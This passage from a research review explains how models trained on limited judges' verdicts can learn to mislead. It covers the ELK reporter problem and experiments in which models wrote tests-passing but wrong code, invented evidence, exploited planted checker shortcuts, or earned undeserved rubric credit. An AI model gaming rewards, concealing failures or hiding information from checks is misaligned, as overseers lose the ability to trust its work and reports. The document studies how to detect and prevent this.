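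The learner in these tests also had the judge's exact beliefs, which no developer would have. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but their size depends on how much the judge's belief reveals. If the judge's trust is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.8, it will infer that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.8, or about 5.6 points, instead of 5. If the judge's trust is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, it will infer 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points. The same error of 0.1 distorts the inferred value much more when the judge thinks NumPy is unlikely to be there.

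Random noise in what the judge sees is easier to correct. In one example, two possible outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the judge's observation points to the right one two times in three. An observation that points to the worse outcome looks worth 0, and one that points to the better outcome looks worth 1. The gap shrinks from three points to one, but the order stays the same, as it did with the distracted judge who erred at random. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the full gap.

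### Modelling beliefs as features

Nobody judging a large software project has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with something closer to how people think, which is beliefs about *features* such as "the robot grasped the ball" or "the proof is correct". The judge cares about each feature to some degree. A trajectory has each feature to some true extent, and after seeing an observation the judge believes it has each feature to some extent. The true return is the sum of the true extents, each multiplied by how much the judge cares about that feature. The judge's score is the same sum with the believed extents.

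Their motivating case is the robot that put its gripper between the camera and the object. If a developer knows that the people watching the video believed the robot had grasped the object, their approval is evidence that they like grasping. The developer can then reward real grasps instead of what the robot did in the video. A judge's verdict can therefore be evidence of what the judge values even when the judge is wrong about the facts.

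The same mathematics applies to a judge who sees all of the work but can't evaluate it. For example, someone may read an entire attempted proof and still be wrong about how correct it is.

Lang and Forré show that the judge's scores determine the true return if the belief model is *complete*. This is guaranteed if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of combinations that the judge believes in after some observation. The condition holds in the CUDA example if the judge cares only about four features: working drivers, working CUDA, a failed installation and a concealed error. Logs with visible results isolate the first three, and the ambiguous log adds the fourth as long as the judge has some suspicion that an error was concealed. The earlier ambiguity disappears because this judge has no feature that distinguishes a success with error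 messages off from any other success.

In one example, extra knowledge about the judge lets a learner work out what the judge wants. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button in one of the squares. The judge sees the scene only from below, so an arrangement and its top-to-bottom mirror image look the same. A learner that allows any pattern of rewards for pressing can't rule out a judge who likes pressing in one arrangement and dislikes it equally in the mirror image, because the two cancel out in every verdict. If the learner knows that the judge doesn't care which way up the scene is, there is no ambiguity.

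In practice no developer knows a judge's exact list of features. Lang and Forré prove that a developer can use a substitute model instead, provided that it is complete and *covers* the true one, meaning that it can express every combination of values and verdicts that the true model allows. They suggest building the substitute from a large pre-trained AI model, whose internal representations may contain human concepts that a simple linear translation can extract. They present this as preliminary and have not tested it.

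A later paper, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), reports that modeling what evaluators believe depends on task-specific facts or measurable beliefs, which limits its use in open-ended conversations. For example, there may be no reference answer for what a user believed after a long exchange about a business plan.

The learned reward can be wrong because the developer is mistaken about the world, as well as about the judge. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption about the effects of actions leads to wrong beliefs about the hidden state, then to wrong features for each trajectory, and finally to a wrong reward. In the CUDA example, a learner that overestimated the chance of a successful installation could draw the wrong conclusion from silence. The analysis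 assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Other kinds of reward would add another error term.

Lang and colleagues mention two ways to avoid modelling the judge. A developer could combine a few expensive verdicts from judges who see everything with many cheap ones from judges who don't. Or the judge could question the model about what the log leaves out. This would bring the judge closer to a full view, but it requires a way to extract the model's actual beliefs in terms people understand.

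A judge who saw more of the work still wouldn't see what happens afterwards. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from *human misprediction*, in which a person rates an answer before its consequences have happened. A customer could read every word of an assistant's advice, approve of it, buy the wrong product and discover the mistake a week later.

### What the theory leaves open

These theorems describe the best policy after unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation. They ignore how hard a policy is to find or carry out, except where the judge objects to the results. In the CUDA example, Lang and colleagues compare six fixed plans, and discarding error messages is as easy for the assistant as any other step. Other kinds of faking would take work, such as inventing a summary of the 300-page report.

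The theory also assumes that the model sees the full state, so it always knows whether the installation failed. Real models often don't know whether their own work is right. A model that can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one can't choose to hide the flaw, though training could still reinforce writing that makes flaws harder to notice.

Lang and colleagues' theory also leaves out the model's own claims. They assume that what the judge sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on what the model does, and they set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. Greenblatt's examples mostly involve misleading reports like this. The theory better fits the tests that passed because they ran the old code, where the judge saw a real result that didn't show what mattered. Experiments with raters who are short of time come closer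 to testing cases with misleading reports.

Training also doesn't have to reach the best policy. A model that discards error messages in one attempt in a million may spend a long time getting better at installing CUDA before RL has much concealment to reinforce, while a model whose training data are full of scripts that discard errors may start concealing failures almost at once. In Lang and colleagues' theory, both models would have the same best policy.

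## Whether it costs less to work out what a judge will believe than what is true

The theory of limited views identifies the behaviour that wins the most approval, but it doesn't determine which behaviour training will find when two win the same amount. A neural network might then learn whichever is simpler to store or quicker to run. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compares reporting what is true with reporting what a judge would believe, and concludes that either could be easier.

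### The diamond and the camera

In their thought experiment, an AI system controls the locks, traps and sensors of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera's current picture and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

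Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture, and the video would look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations, since the tampering explains what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues use the term *latent knowledge* for information that a model uses but doesn't output.

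Developers could attach a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it still answers truthfully when the plans become too sophisticated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country".

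One possible reporter is a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the person's. In this case, it finds the points that hold the diamond and checks which place they belong to. Another is a *human simulator*, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
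|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two kinds of event appear in training, because people have to know the answers in order to label them. Both reporters get all of these right, so they earn the same score. Any mistaken label would favour the simulator, which would copy the mistake. If training needed 10,000 labelled examples to produce a translator, people would have to get far fewer than one label in 10,000 wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought developers could probably manage this, for example by penalising only answers that a person confidently judges to be worse than an alternative, but they saw the tie between the reporters as the harder problem.

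Better-informed labels don't distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that simulates what a person would believe. Suppose an operator knows of a hundred flaws in a camera's software, uses one to hide a theft, and then labels the case truthfully. A typical viewer might not think of that flaw, so a simulator that copied one would answer wrongly. But a simulator that copied an unusually thorough viewer, who checks all hundred flaws, would match every label. If AI assistants taught people more, the simulator could imitate the better-taught people, but it would still miss any attack that depended on something they didn't understand. Such attacks may always exist, because ordinary training might acquire some knowledge with less computation than people would need using any process they understand.

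### What each reporter has to store and compute

The simulator needs a complete model of how people think about the world, a method of reasoning with it, and a way to read the predicted video. The translator needs only a description of how the predictor represents each human concept, and questions about diamonds involve only a few concepts. A preference for simple reporters therefore seems to favour the translator.

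But the computation the simulator needs depends on the human's model, which stays the same size as AI systems grow. The translator has to connect the predictor's concepts to the human's, and there is no obvious limit to how different those concepts can be. If a predictor described a room in terms of physical fields, the translator would have to work from fields to atoms, then to solid objects, then to the number of people in the room.

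Christiano and colleagues work through an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each block of a million, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving or flickering objects. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so a pattern twice as large takes twice as much storage. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and the storage this takes grows more slowly than the patterns do. Running time grows in the same way, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

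Suppose the simulator takes 10 million steps to answer a question, whatever the predictor's size, and the translator has to look at one in every million of the predictor's variables, taking one step for each. The translator takes fewer steps than the simulator when the predictor has fewer than 10 trillion variables, and more above that. This resembles the earlier argument that a judge's limited effort caps the computation needed to imitate the judge.

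The predictor may also make human simulation easier. People affect what cameras show, so a good predictor already needs a model of how people behave, and the reporter could reuse it. A reporter could also avoid translation without imitating anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the problem, treats the human simulator as one case of a reporter that learns to work out answers itself from the predictor's input because translation is too complicated.

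### Reusing what the predictor has worked out

The main argument for the translator is that the simulator can't reason perfectly with a fixed amount of computation. In a Bayes net, computing effects from causes is easy, but inferring the cause of an observation can be extremely hard, because many different causes could have produced it. An encrypted message is the extreme case. So a simulator that reasons as well as it can will answer more accurately the more computation it uses.

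The predictor has already worked out much of what is going on in order to forecast the video, and the translator can look up the result. A bigger predictor does more of this work, so the computation the translator saves can grow along with the computation translation requires.

In the example of the hundred software flaws, if the simulator spends 100,000 steps on each possible attack and every attack uses one flaw, it needs 10 million steps to check all 100 possibilities. If every attack combines three flaws, there are 161,700 possibilities, and checking them takes about 16 billion steps. The translator can skip this search if the predictor has already identified the three flaws. If the translator still examines one in a million of the predictor's variables, it takes fewer steps than the simulator until the predictor has about 16 quadrillion variables.

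The argument works only if the training questions require such searches, people can label them correctly, and the predictor has already solved them for its own purposes. If an operator encrypts a message and asks the reporter what it said, the predictor probably can't tell either, so the translator has no advantage. The translator must also save more computation than any shortcut the simulator could take. Christiano and colleagues didn't have a set of questions that met these conditions, but they thought one might exist, and this objection left them more hopeful than their earlier ones.

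They also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, the last of which is the predicted video. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later tears. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator must determine whether the screen will tear in view of the camera.

The judge's belief becomes easier to predict than the truth if the robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it can be certain that people will believe the diamond is safe while still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or the human's belief will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

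### Comparing answers across cases

A person who can't tell whether one answer is true may still notice that a reporter's answers are inconsistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues call for *consistency checks*, which look for suspicious patterns across many cases.

Suppose some of the vault's plans include a harmless-looking step, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that actually helps corrupt the camera. Among these plans, the vault tampers with the camera 49% of the time and successfully defends the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. The judge notices the step but doesn't know it matters, and would have expected tampering and a successful defence to be about 1% likely each. So when the diamond looks safe, the judge considers the two explanations equally likely.

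Across all these plans, a simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but almost no chance of both. If the two were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, with both happening about 0.5% of the time, as independence predicts. A developer could penalise reporters whose answers show an unexplained correlation like the simulator's.

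To escape the penalty, a simulator would have to adjust its answers using information about where the judge's expectations are wrong. Finding those mistakes by running the predictor on many cases would take a lot of compute, but a much smaller model might reveal the same ones. If the human's net has N variables and the predictor's has a trillion times as many, a model with 2N variables might be enough, and using it repeatedly would still take far less compute than translation. Consistency checks could therefore make honest answers the way to score well with the least compute, or they could just add a fixed amount to the compute needed for cheating. Christiano and colleagues expected that some way of cheating would usually exist, but said their argument that it could take little compute was far from watertight.

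### Making the simulator pay for what it ignores

A translator works with only one predictor and would produce nonsense with another, whereas a simulator works with almost any predictor because it uses only the video. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalising reporters that work with many predictors, but then found that a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't.

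A later proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, tried to repair the idea. It measures a model's cost by its *circuit size*, the number of elementary logical operations needed to run it once. It then charges for the reporter and for whatever part of the predictor the reporter's success leaves undetermined. For a translator to give right answers, the predictor has to contain nearly everything it actually contains. A simulator needs only the predictor's model of people. Under this charge, the translator wins if

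c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(rest of the predictor),

where c is circuit size and the "rest" is everything in the predictor except its model of people.

Suppose the simulator has size 10 and the translator 50, so a simple preference for small circuits favors the simulator. Under the new rule, if the rest of the predictor has size 100, the comparison is 50 against 110 and the translator wins. If the rest has size 20, the comparison is 50 against 30 and the simulator still wins. The proposal therefore helps the translator but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Checking for the expected predictor gate by gate no longer helps the simulator, because each gate it checks adds as much to its total as it saves. A cleverer check might still help, although the proposal gives reasons to think that one would be hard to find.

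### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, ran a contest for proposals to solve it in early 2022. The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, explained that the problem is especially hard when the predictor and people divide up the world in very different ways. According to *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals, and the center awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. Prizes went to proposals that overcame every counterexample already published, and the organisers then looked for new counterexamples.

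Several entrants suggested rewarding variety, because a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while a translator's answers vary with what really happened. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal values as random numbers to pick among the events consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary as much as the translator's without being any more accurate than before.

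A more demanding version rewards the reporter if another AI can do something useful with its answers, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal values, which would be much harder with random answers. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as those about events on the far side of the Moon. Limiting the possible answers and checking them for consistency would make hiding information much harder, though the organisers could imagine cases where it remained easy.

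Other entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what the camera would show. In theory, the best compression would use a human simulator, because it could then discard everything that means nothing to people. The obvious way to do this would require listing every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center didn't know whether there was an approximation that needed little compute. It expected the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

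Christiano and colleagues use these counterexamples as strict tests. They reject a training method if they can describe any plausible way for it to fail, however unlikely, because they want one that works for any future AI. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. The theory shows that neither reporter is always easier, and that which one is easier depends on how far apart the two sets of concepts are, how hard the training questions are, and what else the training penalises. It doesn't establish which reporter today's language models would learn.

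### What strong models learn from weaker ones

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* test a simpler version of the question. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and check whether it copies the weaker model's mistakes. A strong model that copies them resembles a human simulator, while one that gives the right answers anyway resembles a translator.

Collin Burns and colleagues carried out the best-known study in 2023, training strong models on labels from weaker ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strong models corrected some, but not all, of their teachers' errors without seeing any true labels, and did better if they first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. Harris and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple patterns. A strong model may already have a concept that explains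 most of the labels, which makes the concept easier to learn than a list of the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 200 wrong. Of these mistakes, 120 are unrelated, and the other 80 come from believing anything that cites an official source. A student that always gives the right answer matches 800 labels. To match the 120 unrelated mistakes as well, it would have to memorise each one, but it needs only one rule to match the other 80. If it learns only that rule, it matches 880 labels and is right 92% of the time, compared with the teacher's 80%. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its teacher and still copy every mistake that follows a rule, so beating the teacher's accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned to report what is true rather than what the teacher believes.

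How much a student recovers also depends on the training method. Wen, Leike and colleagues had AI agents work on this problem, and the agents' methods recovered far more than the researchers' own tuned methods, though that gain may not carry over to production models.

Other experiments suggest that extracting what is true from an existing model's internal values can take little computation. Harris and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal values predicted whether a claim was true even when its text was misleading, and other research that recovered such information from linear patterns, which are weighted sums of those values and take very little computation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) pursues the same approach with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal values. As Christiano and colleagues foresaw, a probe might find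 what people believe instead of what is true, because the two mostly coincide on statements that people can check.

### Telling a model how good its judge is

Harris and colleagues tried to use a model's ability to represent its judge. Their method describes the judge, including its weaknesses, to the model during training, and then describes a better judge when the model is in use.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting one earned *s* points. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the judge could be persuaded. Accepting a right answer earned 1 point or *s*, whichever was higher, and rejecting a right answer earned nothing.

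If the values of *s* were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer would earn 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that doesn't know *s* could therefore agree with everything and score as well as one that checks every sum. If it knows *s*, it does best by accepting wrong answers only when *s* is above 1, which earns 1.125 points on average, so it has a reason to check the sums whenever the judge is strict.

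The results fit this reasoning. Models trained without a description of the judge accepted wrong answers at a rate of 47.9%, almost the same as before training. When models were trained with accurate descriptions and tested with a description of a judge who couldn't be persuaded, the rate fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Mismatched descriptions didn't help. The method was unreliable, though, since three of the nine training runs kept the original model's tendency to agree.

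In the other experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant. When they asked it for unbiased writing, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The model that graded the responses came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

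These models learned to behave differently for different judges, which is closer to simulating a judge than to ignoring one. Simulating a judge who can't be fooled gives the same answers as telling the truth, if the model can work out the truth. A one-digit sum is an easy test of this, because the question contains all the information needed. Neither experiment included a case like a hidden theft, where the model might have information that no judge in its training had.

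### Answering questions and doing long tasks

The diamond reporter only has to describe a situation that the predictor has already worked out. A model summarizing the 300-page report first has to decide whether to read it carefully. If it has read carefully, it can give a faithful account by reusing its own work, whereas a false account would have to suit the reader's beliefs. If it has skipped most of the pages, it has nothing to reuse, and guessing what the reader will accept could take much less work than going back to read them. The reuse argument therefore gives more reason to expect a model to report finished work honestly than to expect it to do the work.

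In Greenblatt's example, as soon as he asked, Opus 4.5 admitted that it hadn't converted the code. An accurate report would apparently have taken very little effort, while the missing conversion would have taken much more. A method that solved the diamond problem could expose the omission, and a developer could then reward the model only for finishing, but the method wouldn't make the conversion easier.

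Long tasks, unlike single answers, can also make doing the work easier than faking it. A simulator only has to answer yes or no about a given video, but to get the same video without protecting the diamond, a planner has to produce a convincing fake. Christiano and colleagues note that a room in which something has gone badly wrong will keep looking normal only if someone works to make it look normal. Inventing a consistent summary takes similar work, and the amount depends on how many details the judge compares. It takes almost none if the judge looks only at the conclusion, but it may be harder than reading the report if the judge checks each figure against the others.

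## Experiments in which approval and quality came apart

In four experiments, researchers trained models on the verdicts of a limited judge and used a better check, such as an answer key or a stronger panel of judges, to see whether approval and quality rose together. Some of the results also show how much effort it took to fool the judge.

### People with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

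For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

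This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with an individual evaluator's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The program's correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. Running two easy tests took less work than checking the program properly, and it predicted people's verdicts better.

The researchers then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 computing students for the programming task. Reading evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Programming evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

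| Measure | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-pass rate, f | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

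The false-pass rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong more than half the time.

Most of the extra approval for programs probably came from wrong ones. Suppose 35% of the programs were right both before and after training, which is roughly the starting model's accuracy. Raising f, the approval rate for wrong programs, from 29.6% to 47.9% on the other 65% would account for about 12 of the 14.3 points by which approval rose. This looks like what the theory of limited views calls deceptive inflation.

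The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the problem's official tests, while the program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

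On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a better reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness rose, and the false-pass rate rose much less than it had with the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, more than RL itself, led the models to mislead people.

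But approval rose only slightly in this control, or even fell. On the reading task, the better reward gave the model no incentive to improve its arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The models got better at the task without getting much more approval, which counts against the claim that good work is the easiest way to satisfy an evaluator.

### The stories that the models could not read

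Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) found serious problems with the reading experiment when they tried to build on its code. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens before passing it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

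A model that answered the remaining 12–14% perfectly and guessed the others at random would be right 56 or 57% of the time. Training could hardly have improved accuracy, and the reward model couldn't have detected any improvement. It could judge only whether an argument sounded good. In the rerun of the original code, the trained models gave the same letter as their answer about 98% of the time.

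Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model, this time giving both the model and its judge the full stories. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the models didn't learn to read. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original fall, although the researchers' summary attributes it entirely to the lack of information. They did not test the newer model and the reasoning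 separately.

The critique covers one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect there. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how often models act on it in ordinary training with paid raters.

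The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software often cuts texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. That is a realistic limit on a judge, but it doesn't explain why the model doing the task should lack the story too, since people who skim a summary usually expect its writer to have read the report.

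In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers trained models with RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more common on a benchmark about marketplace advice. The counts measure how the models wrote, so they don't show whether the models could have earned the same ratings by giving better advice.

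### How early a model can earn the reward

False-pass rates don't show how much effort a model needs to produce a false pass. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that effort from models' written reasoning. Counting the words doesn't work, because a model can use a shortcut and still write a long, plausible explanation. In their runs, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way whether or not a model was using a shortcut.

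Their measure, called TRACE, instead finds how much of the reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Let the model write out its full reasoning for a problem.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 10% or 50% of its length.
3. At each point, force the model to answer immediately. In mathematics, the researchers took five answers at each cut.
4. Work out the average reward for those answers, and plot it against the share of the reasoning that the model had available.
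5. Calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose a model solving a problem honestly would earn an average reward of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used is about 0.28. A model that has learned to copy a hidden answer might earn 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.90. A response counts as suspicious if its area is larger than the average for the same model before RL.

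This is the closest to a direct comparison of effort, because it compares a shortcut with real work on the same kind of problem and with the same reward. If a model can earn the reward after a tenth of its reasoning, it evidently didn't need the rest. In one example, a model worked through a question about triangles in a cube, reached a wrong result, appeared to correct itself, and gave the right answer. But when the researchers forced it to answer early, it already gave the right number, which they had hidden in the prompt.

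The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves. In the mathematics problems, they either disguised the correct answer as a problem number or made the checker accept any negative number. In the programming problems, they either put a solution in the prompt or made the checker accept any program containing the word "else". They trained several sizes of Qwen2.5 and labelled an answer as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the shortcut.

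On the negative-number problems, models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. This was almost impossible for an AI monitor to spot by reading the reasoning, because the reasoning was fine. The researchers compared TRACE with the monitor by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method catches most cases and raises few false alarms. For a model trained with hidden answers in mathematics, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

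In another test, the researchers made the hidden answer harder to use. Instead of 12, the hint might be 3×3+3, and some hints needed two or three steps of arithmetic. Models learned to exploit the plain hint within a few training steps and took longer with each added step of arithmetic, but they eventually earned nearly the full reward in every case. Making the hint harder to use delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, at least while using the hint remained easier than solving the problem.

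These results can't show that faking good work is usually easy, because the researchers chose shortcuts that were easier than the task and that worked every time a model used them. TRACE also assumes that cheating takes less effort than doing the task. It would miss a model that needed a long chain of reasoning to work out how to fool its judge, because that model's curve would look like an honest model's. It would also mistake overthinking on easy problems for cheating, because the model could have answered early.

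Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, also tested TRACE on a weakness that nobody had planted. On multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school admission test, a model can guess without reasoning. Guessing takes almost no effort, but with five options it succeeds only one time in five, so it earns far less reward than copying a hidden answer. During training, the model's scores on the training questions rose much more than its scores on new ones. TRACE reached an F1 of about 0.6 on the logic questions and on programming. On mathematics, its F1 was at most 0.53 early in training, before hacking had become the model's dominant behaviour.

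### A judge with a checklist

Many open-ended tasks have no answer to hide. Developers increasingly use rubrics for these, which list what a good response should contain, and a model checks each item. If item k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the judge says that the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. They distinguished two reasons the reward might rise without the answers getting better. The judge might give credit for items the response didn't satisfy, or the rubric might leave out something that matters.

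To study the judge's mistakes, they trained one version of the model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They compared both judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. On responses from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of items in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

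Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured exploitation as the share, by weight, of items for which the model had just started to get credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true shares were probably higher, because an item counted only if the whole panel rejected it.

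The weak judge's scores kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training and reached 0.316.

Of more than 53,000 items that the judges wrongly credited, 36% had several parts, and the response satisfied only some of them, such as naming a drug's dose but not the risk that the rubric also asked for. In another 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had only implied it or left out the supporting detail. In the remaining 29%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but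 in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training, so the model seems to have produced more of the same kinds of flawed answers instead of finding new ways to get undeserved credit.

That makes these false passes look easy to produce, since half-satisfying an item usually takes less knowledge than fully satisfying it, though the researchers didn't measure the effort. When they repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These larger models were presumably better able to give full answers, but they relied on the judge's mistakes just as much.

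Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. A smaller gap means the model's default behavior is closer to its behavior when shown the rubric. The gap shrank throughout training with the strong judges, but with the weak judges it stopped shrinking partway through, and sometimes widened, while the judge's scores kept rising. The later gains in approval from the weak judges evidently came from something other than following the rubric as the model understood it.

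A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

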